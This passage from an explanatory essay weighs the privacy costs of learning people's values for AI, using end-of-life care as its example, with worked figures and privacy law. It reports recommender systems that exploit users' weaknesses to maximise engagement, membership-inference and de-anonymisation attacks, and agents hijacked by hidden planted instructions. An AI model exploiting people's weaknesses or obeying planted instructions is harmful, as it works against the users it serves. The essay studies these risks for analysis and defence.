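| He is calm about hospitals | 86% | 99.5% |
| Half of patients are afraid | 63% | 67% |
| He is afraid of hospitals | 50% | 50% |

Without information on whether this man is afraid, the system can never get above two-thirds, however many refusals it records. That one fact would help more than a decade of appointment records. But if he is afraid, the system will have collected something private about him and still be unable to determine what he wants.

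### Can general assumptions replace personal data?

One reply is that psychologists have studied human error for decades, so a system could use general facts about people instead of collecting data on individuals. The middle row of the table shows this. The general fact doesn't reveal what the man wants, but it keeps the system from assigning 99.5% probability to something that may be false.

General facts are more useful for setting a default. Suppose 61% of the region's patients refuse hospital. If half of patients are afraid, that figure is consistent with only 30% putting comfort first (0.3 × 0.86 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.61), although someone going by a simple headcount would conclude that most do. The region could correct its headcount without knowing anything about any particular patient.

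The correction depends heavily on the assumed level of fear. If only a fifth of patients are afraid, the same 61% implies that about 56% put comfort first, which reverses the majority. The refusals can't show which assumption is right, so the region would need other evidence, perhaps from interviews with a few hundred volunteers. Those interviews would intrude on privacy somewhat, but much less than keeping a file on all 10,000 adults.

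Some researchers have built specific human errors into their algorithms' models of behavior. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue the present. This approach should work if people's errors match the biases it assumes. But people differ in how prone they are to each bias, and measuring that for one person requires data about that person.

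People also disagree about what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and other work in which people described their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. The woman who refuses to stop treatment believes that only God may end a life. A programmer who shares her faith would treat her refusal as an expression of her values, while one who doesn't might attribute it to fear of death. More data about her wouldn't settle this, because the two programmers disagree about how to interpret the data.

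General assumptions therefore weaken the third premise for a population, where a system needs only the average, but they weaken it much less for a particular patient.

### Learning people's weaknesses

A system that separates wants from errors also learns what a person's errors are. Gorman and Armstrong argue that this is dangerous, because anyone who knows a person's weaknesses can exploit them. They built a simple simulation of a service that recommends one video a day. Each video has features that match a user's preferences, such as genre, and features that work on the user's weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches to the end is:

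P = e^(−a − b)

Here a measures how far the video is from the user's preferences, and b how far it is from the user's weaknesses. The user gains 10 − 100a points from watching, compared with doing something else. A video with a at 0.05 and b at 0.5 suits the user well but isn't very gripping. The user finishes it 58% of the time and gains 5 points. A second video, with a at 0.2 and b at 0.05, suits the user badly but is hard to turn off. The user finishes it 78% of the time and loses 10 points. A service that wants people to finish videos will choose the second.

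Across 150 simulated users, a service that had information about both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of videos but left them about 2.4 points worse off on average. A service that always chose the video each user would most enjoy got only 46% finished but left users about 3 points better off. A service that started with information about preferences alone did less harm at first, but its recommendations got worse as it learned users' weaknesses from which videos they finished.

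Gorman and Armstrong chose the formulas, so the simulation shows how this harm could arise but not how common it is. They conclude that a system should learn values directly rather than infer them from behaviour and a list of human errors.

Real platforms provide better evidence. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues ran an experiment with about 800 Twitter users, which they published in 2025. They asked each user about the tweets that Twitter's engagement algorithm chose for them and the latest tweets from the accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets largely by predicted clicks, replies and similar behaviour, so the experiment tested revealed preferences against stated ones.

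Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so clicks do contain some information about what people want. But users did not prefer the political tweets it chose, 62% of which expressed anger, compared with 52% of the political tweets in the chronological feed. When the researchers re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the feed contained less anger and less hostility towards the other side, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

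A click can also be a sign of dissatisfaction. Gorman and Armstrong describe an experiment that found "negative engagement", in which people clicked on links because they couldn't find what they wanted. A system that maximised clicks would have made the service worse. Medical records have the same weakness. A record that a patient rang the ward six times in one night doesn't show whether the patient was getting excellent attention or none.

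### What behaviour gives away

Behaviour can reveal a great deal about who people are even when it is a poor guide to what they want. In a well-known early demonstration, published in 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel studied more than 58,000 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook likes and filled in questionnaires about themselves. They reduced each person's likes to 100 numbers and used these to predict personal traits.

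Given one random Democrat and one random Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. It did so 82% of the time for Christians and Muslims, and 88% for gay and straight men. These figures measure accuracy on pairs, not the share of individuals labelled correctly. Labelling individuals is harder when one group is much larger than the other. The model relied mostly on less obvious likes, such as bands and television programmes. Fewer than 5% of the gay users, for example, had liked explicitly gay pages. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

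Kosinski and his colleagues needed thousands of labelled examples to train their model, but a language model can make similar guesses from ordinary writing without special training. In a study first released in 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked it to guess eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one of their examples, a commuter's complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" points to Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

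The researchers checked GPT-4's guesses against those of human readers, and counted only attributes that the readers could identify with some confidence. So the 85% doesn't measure how often an ordinary comment reveals its writer's attributes. The result does show that a machine can do quickly what used to take a patient human investigator, and language models have improved a lot since then.

Language models can also work out who wrote something. In 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested whether they could match pseudonymous online accounts to the same person's other writing. In their most successful test, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. It may therefore take only a few steps to link a record of someone's behaviour under a made-up name to their real one.

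None of these studies predicted what anyone would want at the end of life. Sorensen and colleagues found that demographic facts are usually weak predictors of how people judge things outside politics. The hospital region could learn a patient's age, income and home town from her messages and still be no better at predicting whether she would accept a ventilator. Her religion would be more informative, but she may reasonably want to keep it private.

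### Consent and the law

People can refuse to answer a survey, but they usually get no chance to refuse being observed unless the law requires somebody to ask them. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing personal data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions or ethnic origin, as well as data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. It lists exceptions, the best known of which is the person's explicit consent.

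The word "reveal" leaves open whether the ban covers facts that an organisation could only infer. The EU's Court of Justice answered this in 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required people who ran publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published part of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers can usually infer the person's sexual orientation from that name, and the court held that this was enough for Article 9 to apply.

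Later judgments extended the same approach to everyday behaviour. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that records of visits to certain websites and apps can fall under Article 9, even if the conclusions they suggest are wrong or the company isn't looking for them. It also held that visiting a website doesn't count as making the information public. In 2024, the court held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

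On this reading, a system that infers a woman's faith from her shopping is handling data about her religious beliefs and needs an exception to do so. Explicit consent is one exception, but she can't give it if she can no longer speak. Another covers patients who can't consent, but only when the processing is necessary to protect someone's vital interests, which is an awkward basis for predicting that a patient would rather stop treatment. A third lets health professionals bound by secrecy use such data to treat her. It probably covers a doctor reading her notes, but it is much less clear whether it covers a company building a model from her purchases.

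The law may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that would keep the ban in Article 9 but add an exception for developing and operating AI systems. In the Commission's version, developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they find, unless removal would take disproportionate effort. The exception would help a company that collects people's beliefs by accident while gathering text for a chatbot, but it would be hard to use for a system designed to learn what patients believe. The EU's data protection authorities want the scope of the exception clarified, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

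The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by another law firm, reports that the Council would add safeguards to the exception for sensitive data and explain when coded records count as personal data. The same records could be personal data for a hospital that knows which patient each code refers to, but not for an outside company that has no reasonable means of finding out.

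Supporters call this a clarification, since the definition of personal data stays the same. The campaign group noyb calls it a narrowing, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Both can be right, because the definition could keep its wording and still cover fewer records in practice. CED (2026), which represents European dentists, had already objected that a company could sell such health records or train AI on them without following the rules for sensitive data. The change would greatly affect value learning, which often relies on linked data without names.

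The Council's text also includes a new article on AI. According to noyb, it would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, so they would generally not need consent. This would cover even people who were never their customers, and messages and posts from decades ago. People could object in specific cases, but only if they knew about the processing. Legitimate interest alone doesn't lift Article 9's ban on processing data about beliefs and health, so companies would still need one of its exceptions to use that data.

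None of this is law yet. The European Parliament was still discussing the package in November 2026. In *Ranking*, noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules for it to consider. Once Parliament adopts a position, it must negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Until a new law takes effect, Article 9 and the court's broad reading of it continue to apply.

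## Can people simply be asked?

People who are asked a question know that they are disclosing something, and they can refuse to answer or explain themselves. A man who turned down a hospital bed because his brother died in one can say that he is frightened but wants to live, which no record of his refusals would show. How much privacy people give up depends on the method, which could be a form with a few dozen boxes or a two-hour conversation about their whole lives.

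### A form with 57 items

The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures the 19 values in the later version of Schwartz's theory. Each of its 57 items describes a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used answers from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans to test whether a person's value profile helps a chatbot give advice that fits them.

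They score each value relative to the person's own average, so a positive score means the value matters more to her than average. When she asks a question, a classifier rates how relevant each value is to it (0, 0.5 or 1). The system multiplies each value's score by its relevance and passes the two values with the highest products to the chatbot. It also names up to two relevant values that she scores below her average, so the chatbot gives them less weight.

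Suppose a woman asks whether her mother should have a feeding tube:

| Value | Her score | Relevance to the question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +1.5 | 1 | **1.5** |
| Caring | +0.9 | 0.5 | **0.45** |
| Personal security | +0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Independent action | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Pleasure | −1.1 | 0 | 0 |

The chatbot learns that she ranks tradition and caring highest and independent action low, but nothing about her views on pleasure or the other 14 values.

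For the test, a language model wrote 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict. In one, a relative wonders whether to press help on an exhausted aunt who insists that she can nurse a grandmother alone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh picked 152 of the 959 profiles, choosing ones as different from each other as possible, and had chatbots answer a held-out set of the scenarios for each. Another language model then rated how strongly every response expressed each value. The figures below compare that ranking with the person's own, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

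| What the chatbot received | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and politics | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Only the values relevant to the question | **0.37** | **0.54** | **0.35** |

Demographic details were almost worthless. The full profile helped, but a few well-chosen values helped more, on all three models. (Adding special training for each value raised Llama's figure to 0.52.)

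The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The same classifier chose which values to disclose and which values counted towards the score, which favours the selective method. The very unusual profiles probably also make personalisation look more useful than it would be for ordinary people. When 51 human readers rated a sample of responses on a six-point scale, they found the chosen values only 0.19 points stronger in the personalised responses than in those written without a profile. The study did not test whether the advice was better for the person receiving it.

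Still, the result suggests that the model writing an answer needs at most four values at a time. This reduces how much is disclosed for each answer, but the system still needs a full profile because it has to consult all 19 scores to choose which ones to pass on. A company that kept the prompts could also piece together much of the profile after enough questions. The relevant values may also be the sensitive ones. For example, hiding a patient's views on pleasure does little for her privacy if the hospital reveals that her views on feeding tubes depend on tradition.

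Poole and Jahanbakhsh call value profiles sensitive personal data, and they want people to be able to withdraw their consent. They warn that a profile good enough to tailor advice to someone would also work for tailoring a sales pitch or a political message.

### Predicting the questions a person skipped

A longer questionnaire lets a system guess answers that the person never gave. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* used 253 questions from the World Values Survey, which about 93,000 people had answered. The researchers gave models up to 200 of a person's answers and asked them to predict 39 others, for 800 people. On a simplified version of the questions, the results were:

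| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 of the person's answers | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide, for everyone | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among people with similar answers | 73.7% |
| A small model trained on other people's answers, plus 200 of the person's | 74.7% |

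GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did worse with 200 of a person's answers than a method that used no information about the person. Newer models may well do better. But the last two rows show that most of the value of personal answers came from comparing them with linked answers from many other people, and that one person's long questionnaire helped little on its own.

The benefit also varied by topic. The 200 answers didn't improve GPT-4o's predictions about economic values, but they raised its accuracy on religious values from 37% to 73%. Those answers could include some about religion, so the result doesn't show that the model can infer people's faith from unrelated views, such as those on taxes. But if someone answers a few questions about religion and skips one she finds too personal, a model may still be able to predict her answer, and refusing protects her privacy less when thousands of similar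 people have answered.

The researchers acknowledge that fitting AI to individual values requires "deeply private information about individual values and preferences", and that people may confide even more in a system that seems to share their outlook. They call for informed consent.

### Two hours with an interviewer

An interview lets people say what matters to them without choosing from a list. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. They have since revised the paper with a 2026 model. The system asked people for their life stories, their views on society and any experience of arrest in the family, and followed up on their answers. The average transcript had about 6,500 words.

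The participants then filled in surveys and played games for real money. The researchers built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the interview transcript and telling it to answer as that person. They tested the twins on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, after removing questions that overlapped with the interview.

People don't answer perfectly consistently, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. They gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Dividing a twin's accuracy by 79.5% gives a normalised score, which compares the twin with the person's own consistency:

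| Basis for the prediction | Correct | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 84% |
| The full interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Readers of the last column need to keep the first row in mind. An earlier version of the study became well known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was a normalised score, and that twins built from demographics got about 70%. A guess that treats everybody alike can score 75% on this scale, so an 85% twin is less close to a copy of someone than it sounds.

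The full interview scored nine percentage points higher than demographics, and a random fifth of the transcript kept about three-quarters of that gain. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, because that fifth was drawn from all over a two-hour conversation. Ordinary survey answers alone did as well as the interview (69.3%), so the region might get most of the benefit without collecting anyone's life story.

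In their interviews, participants directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions and gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, one participant mentioned being a student, and the model inferred that they probably had no supervisor at work. A patient who agrees to talk about her childhood hasn't necessarily agreed to let a system infer her views on assisted dying, and she can't tell as she talks which remark will reveal them.

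The interviews didn't help predict choices in the money games. The twins' average error was about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than assuming that everyone behaves like the average participant. What people say about themselves may not show how they act when they have something to lose, and they can have a lot to lose in a choice about treatment.

Other tests have been less favourable to twins. In 2025, Tianyi Peng and colleagues built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the twins with the people in 19 new studies. The twins' responses had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the people's, and were little better than those of a model given no information about the person. Park and colleagues repeated some of Peng's checks on their own twins. Twins built from demographics matched a generic simulation 75% of the time and the actual person 61%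 of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys matched the simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time, so they captured something individual. The two studies probably got different results partly because they predicted different things, and opinions on familiar social issues are easier to predict than behaviour in a new experiment.

Even accurate twins can misrepresent a population. Park's best prompted twins gave less varied answers than the participants did, and the twins' answers matched political ideology more closely. If the region polled 10,000 such twins, it would probably underestimate how much its residents disagree.

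Modelling a population may not require twins. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that uses no interviews and no individual training records. On held-out questions from survey series it had seen in training, about 4.5% of its simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% for the national figures. General-purpose Claude models did better on entirely new questions. The model still depends on people having answered the surveys it was trained on.

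### Asking for reasons

Researchers use surveys and interviews to try to find out what each person thinks. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask people which considerations are wise in a given situation and combine the answers into a "moral graph".

Their process has two stages. First, a chatbot asks each participant how an AI model should respond to a difficult request, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks what good the slogan is meant to protect, or asks about a time when the participant faced a similar choice. It keeps asking until it can write a "values card", a short list of what the participant pays attention to when choosing well. People who all say they value honesty can end up with different cards, because one person watches for overconfident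 claims and another for moments when speaking takes courage.

In the second stage, participants read short stories about someone who moves from one value to another and say whether that person became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context in which it applies. An algorithm originally designed to rank web pages then finds the highest-ranked values by passing support along the arrows. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, some of the support for A over B also goes to D.

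Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, who took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value was placed fairly. In the abortion case, the value most common among women who had considered or had an abortion rose in the ranking as more people took part, although the system had no instruction to treat these women as experts.

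The finished graph contains values, contexts and arrows, so a hospital could use it without modeling or profiling anyone. But the conversations used to build it include private details. In 60 of them, participants said they had considered or had an abortion, and the researchers found those conversations by running a prompt over the transcripts. Klingefjord and colleagues also want people to be able to inspect the process by tracing each winning value back to the individuals who contributed it. If the region deleted the conversations to protect its residents, nobody could fully check where the graph came from.

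The method has other weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been judging the storytelling. The arrows also follow the majority, which would be a problem in population B, where the minority feels much more strongly. And the graph works only if the system knows the context. The girl in the example mentions her religion and pregnancy herself. If a patient can't speak, doctors might learn from the graph that it is wise to honour a dying person's faith, but not whether this patient has one.

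A dialogue about reasons can also produce a model of each person. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, tested such a system with 30 people. In the main study, 21 of them taught it what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple game where an agent picks apples near its neighbours' orchards. Each participant watched a few clips and said whether the agent had been respectful and why. The system guessed the rule behind their answers, suggested things they might have overlooked, and then asked about the clips it was least sure of.

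People meant quite different things by respect, and the individual models captured these differences better than the baseline systems did. Choosing the most informative questions keeps the conversation short. But each person's reward model consists of a language model plus that person's own explanations, so an operator can't delete the explanations and keep the model.

### Asking instead of tracking

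The case for asking is strongest where companies already watch people closely. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) make this case for the systems that choose what people see online. Because a conventional recommender doesn't understand posts, it learns what a post is like from the people who click on it, and what a user is like from how her clicks compare with theirs. It therefore needs to log an enormous number of clicks. A language model can read the post, ask the user what she wants, and write that down in words she can inspect and correct. Behavioural records would then be optional, and users or regulators could forbid them without making the recommendations worse.

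Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, had already suggested that an agent could learn a person's values by talking with her about them. The approach is also meant to reveal what people want on reflection. For example, someone who can't stop reading angry posts could tell the agent to leave them out.

It is a good argument against mass tracking, but a weaker one against keeping personal records. The proposed system still needs to store a description of each user's preferences and a record of what it has shown her. Lazar and colleagues accept that a more accurate description is a greater privacy risk, and conclude that users themselves should keep tight control of it. They also note that no current agent is immune to hidden instructions planted in the material it reads. So an attacker could take over an agent that holds a detailed account of its owner's values. Lazar and colleagues were proposing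 a line of research, so the claim that such a system would recommend just as well without behavioural data still needs to be tested at scale.

### People who hold back

Asking works only if people answer truthfully, and on sensitive subjects many don't. In 2007, Rachel Jones and Kathryn Kost compared a US government survey with counts from abortion providers and found that women had reported only 47% of their abortions. In 1993, Kirk Hadaway and colleagues estimated that American church attendance was about half what people told pollsters. In both cases, people shifted their answers towards what they thought was respectable. In the hospital region, a churchgoer who would rather stop treatment might tell an interviewer that she wants to live as long as possible, and a system that relied on her answer would continue the treatment against her wishes.

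If the region adds up ratings of how strongly residents feel, people also have a strategic reason to exaggerate.

Some people are more candid with a machine. Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues found in 2014 that people were less afraid of disclosing things to a virtual interviewer when they believed it was fully automated than when they believed a human was operating it. AI interviewers might therefore reduce misreporting by getting people to say things they would have kept from another person. Their answers would be more accurate, but they would lose more privacy if anyone else later read the transcript.

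### People who don't answer

Answering also takes time. A two-hour interview with each of the region's 10,000 adults would take 20,000 hours of their time, however little the AI interviewer cost. Lazar and colleagues admit they have no easy solution to the burden on users. Many people also avoid the subject of their own death. A 2017 review of US studies by Kuldeep Yadav and colleagues found that only about 37% of adults had completed any advance directive, a document stating what treatment they would want.

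People who don't answer a survey often differ from those who do, so the region can't always rely on asking a sample. In population B, 7,000 people prefer comfort by 1 point and 3,000 prefer prolonging life by 4 points, for a true average of −0.5. Suppose the minority distrusts the hospital, so that only 20% of them return an anonymous form, compared with 50% of the majority. The region receives 3,500 ratings of +1 and 600 of −4. These average about +0.27, so the region would choose the wrong default even though everyone who replied was honest.

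Sending out more forms wouldn't help if the response rates stayed the same. Pollsters usually correct for uneven response rates by giving extra weight to the groups that answered less. To do that, the region would need to know which facts separate the two camps. Age and income probably don't, but religion might, so the region would have to ask respondents their religion and find out how common each religion is among people who refused. That would make its anonymous two-question form more intrusive and give the distrustful minority another reason to throw it away.

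### The record that candid answers leave

The better people answer, the more sensitive the resulting file becomes:

| Method | What each person gives | What it yields | What the file contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value questionnaire | 57 ratings | Advice closer to the person's priorities | A ranking of 19 values |
| Survey statements | Up to 200 answers | Modest predictions of other answers, better with many people's linked data | Views on religion, ethics and politics |
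| Interview | About two hours | Better predictions of attitudes, but not of choices with money at stake | A life story, including facts about family and friends |
| Moral graph | About 15 minutes | Shared guidance, with no predictions about anyone | Personal reasons and the experiences behind them |

A shopping record may suggest that someone is religious, but an interview transcript can contain their doubts about their faith, in their own words, and the name of the priest they told. They would also find it harder to deny a recording of the interview than an inference from their purchases.

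Promises of confidentiality don't always hold. In the early 2000s, researchers for a Boston College project interviewed former members of armed groups in Northern Ireland, who understood that the tapes would stay sealed until their deaths. In 2011, the US government subpoenaed some of the tapes on behalf of the British authorities, and police in Northern Ireland eventually received several of them for a murder investigation. Chatbot conversations carry a similar risk. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had erased.

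A hospital could delete its recordings and keep only summaries, which would spare patients from hearing their own voices played back. But the summaries would still contain most of what patients might have wanted to keep private, because a summary can predict a person's answers almost as well as the transcript. When Park and colleagues replaced each transcript with a bulleted summary, the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%.

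## Can a population's values be learned while each person's answers stay hidden?

The hospital region needs only totals and averages to set a default for 10,000 adults. It could therefore delete the names from residents' answers, or keep the answers secret and release only a model or some totals. Each of these steps protects residents less than it seems to.

### Why removing names is not enough

A person's answers, when linked together, can identify that person. In 2006, Netflix released film ratings from about 500,000 unnamed subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that someone who knew only a little about a subscriber could easily find their record. Using the Internet Movie Database, a public film website, they matched known users to their Netflix records and uncovered their apparent political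 preferences.

Answers about values could be just as distinctive. Twenty yes-or-no questions can be answered in 1,048,576 ways, which is more than 100 for each adult in the region. Real answers cluster, so some residents would give the same set of answers. But a neighbour who has heard a woman's views on half a dozen public issues might find her row and read her answers about dying.

Even if the region releases only a trained model, an attacker can sometimes tell which comparisons the model learned from, which is called membership inference. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, looked at how preference training changes the probability that a chatbot gives each of two answers. If training made the preferred answer much more likely and the rejected one less likely, the pair was probably in the training data.

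They tried this attack on chatbots trained with votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. For one chatbot trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, the attack scored a random training pair above a random unused pair 93% of the time. The figure was 52%, hardly better than guessing, when the chatbot learned from a reward model's scores instead. The attack also did little better than guessing against the same DPO-trained model on a simpler task with film reviews. It requires a copy of a suitable reference model, such as the one the developers started from, and it doesn't reveal who supplied a comparison. However, someone who already knows which question a patient answered might use a similar attack to find out which option she picked.

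Totals carry a different risk, because comparing them can reveal one person's answer. Suppose the hospital reports that 31 of the 100 patients on a ward want their lives prolonged, and then that 30 of the 99 patients other than the woman in bed 12 do. Subtracting shows that she does too. Refusing to answer such obvious pairs of questions isn't enough to prevent this kind of leak. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that someone who obtains enough totals for random groups of people can reconstruct nearly everyone's answer, even if every total is slightly wrong. To prevent this, the errors must be at least roughly the square root of the number of people, or about 100 for the region's 10,000 adults.

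If a subgroup could be any list of residents, a model that accurately answered every question about subgroups' values would be open to the same attack, because its answers would together contain the whole database. A general model is much safer, because it can't answer questions about the patients in beds 1 to 50, and a small one has no room to store 10,000 people's answers. The danger grows as designers add detail. A shared-structure model that keeps every resident's weights can produce a total for any list of names. Even a model that accepts only descriptions could be asked about retired miners over 90 in a particular village, and there may be only one such person, whose values the answer would reveal.

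### A limit on what one person can change

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a response to these attacks. It requires that the published result would have been about as likely if any one person had given different data:

P(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in O)

Here M is the procedure that turns data into a result, O is any set of possible results, and D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's data. The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of a result. The limit is about 11% at ε = 0.1, a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, and a factor of about 22,000 at ε = 10.

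An exact count fails this test, because if one resident changes her answer the count goes from 3,000 to 3,001 with certainty. The procedure therefore has to include some randomness. (Many practical methods also allow a very small probability, δ, that the limit doesn't hold.)

The formula also limits what an observer can learn. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a person's choice between two answers. Seeing the published result can multiply an observer's odds that she chose the first answer by at most e^ε, whatever those odds were before. This holds however clever the observer is, and further analysis of the result can't weaken it. The Netflix release had no such limit, so outside knowledge was enough to identify people in it.

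### Randomised response

One way to meet the definition is to let people add randomness to their own answers. The statistician Stanley Warner suggested in 1965, before the definition existed, that this would make people less evasive.

Suppose 30% of the region's adults hold that doctors must prolong life whatever the circumstances. The hospital asks each of them whether they hold this view. Before answering, each person tosses two coins in private. If both land heads, they give the opposite of their true answer, and otherwise they tell the truth. Everyone therefore answers truthfully with probability 3/4. The hospital can expect this share of "yes" answers:

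0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.40

It knows how the coins work, so it can reverse the calculation: (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.30. The usual formula for the standard error of this estimate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / n) / 0.5, where n is the number of people. This gives about 1 percentage point for 10,000 people, which is accurate enough for a default, and about 10 points for a subgroup of 100.

A person who holds the view says "yes" three times as often as a person who doesn't, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. In general, each person answers truthfully with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1). *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies this rule to preference labels.

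Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular patient holds the view. If she then sees that the patient said "yes", she should raise that chance to 0.225 / 0.40, or 56%. If the patient said "no", she should lower it to 12.5%. The nurse has learned something, but the patient can truthfully say that the coins may have produced her answer. The patient doesn't have to trust the hospital, because nobody else ever knew her true answer.

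If residents trust the hospital with their true answers, it can publish a far more accurate estimate. It counts the 3,000 "yes" answers, adds one random number drawn from a Laplace distribution and publishes the result. For the same privacy budget, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 people, compared with an error of roughly 100 people for randomised response.

This method also works for strength of preference, such as the ratings that average −0.5 in population B. If ratings range from −4 to +4, one person can change the total by at most 8, so the noise must be eight times larger. That noise still moves the average by only about 0.001. As long as people's ratings are honest and comparable, the region can choose a default by total welfare and publish almost nothing about any individual.

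### The budget runs out

These figures are for a single question. When the region publishes several results about the same people, the budgets add up. At ln 3 per question, 50 questions use a total budget of about 55, which makes the factor e^ε about 7 followed by 23 zeros. The risk is real if several questions depend on the same belief. Suppose five questions depend on one religious belief, and four of a woman's five randomised answers suggest that she holds it. An observer who was 30% sure beforehand should now be 92% sure.

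The region could instead keep each person's total budget at ln 3 and divide it between the questions. The error then depends on how it collects the answers:

| How the region asks 50 questions | Standard error for each question |
|---|---|
| Everyone answers all 50 by randomised response | About 46 percentage points |
| Each person answers one of the 50 by randomised response | About 7 points |
| A trusted collector adds noise to all 50 counts | About 0.6 points |

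Without a trusted collector, it is much better to ask each person one question than to ask everyone all of them. But this gives up the linked answers that the region needs to tell a mild majority from a strong minority. (Statisticians can show that the total grows more slowly if they accept a small δ, which helps when there are many questions.)

Two noisy answers per person can be enough to tell two populations apart. The share of people who pick comfort both times is 10.7 percentage points higher in population B than in population A. If people randomise both answers at the 3/4 setting, the gap shrinks to a quarter of that, or 2.7 points. With 10,000 people the standard error is about 0.25 points, so the region could still detect the gap. The total privacy budget would be 2.2 per person.

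A person's answers are harder to protect when there are more of them. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) sets one privacy budget for all of a person's answers. It shows that, when each person gives many answers, the error of randomised response grows with the square root of the number of answers per person. Collecting ten times as many answers from everyone makes the error about three times larger, because each answer gets only a tenth of the budget. The paper's own method averages each person's contribution to the training, removes outliers and then adds noise, so its error falls as people answer more questions. However, it needs a trusted party to see the real answers.

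### A test on the World Values Survey

Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, tried three methods on answers from the World Values Survey. They took 94 questions on subjects such as religion, democracy and gender equality, and had a language model reword each one 20 times. In the main tests, the correct label for a question was usually the median answer of the people in the target group. They then trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, to predict the labels, with 1,500 rewordings for training and 380 for testing. These are the best results for Qwen, where the error is the average distance from the correct answer:

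| Method | Where the noise goes | Error, as a share of the scale | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nowhere | 9.2% | None |
| Randomised response | The median answer | 8.9% | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | A random choice of label that favours common answers | 12.9% | 32 |
| Noisy training | Each update to the model | 14.5% | 513 |

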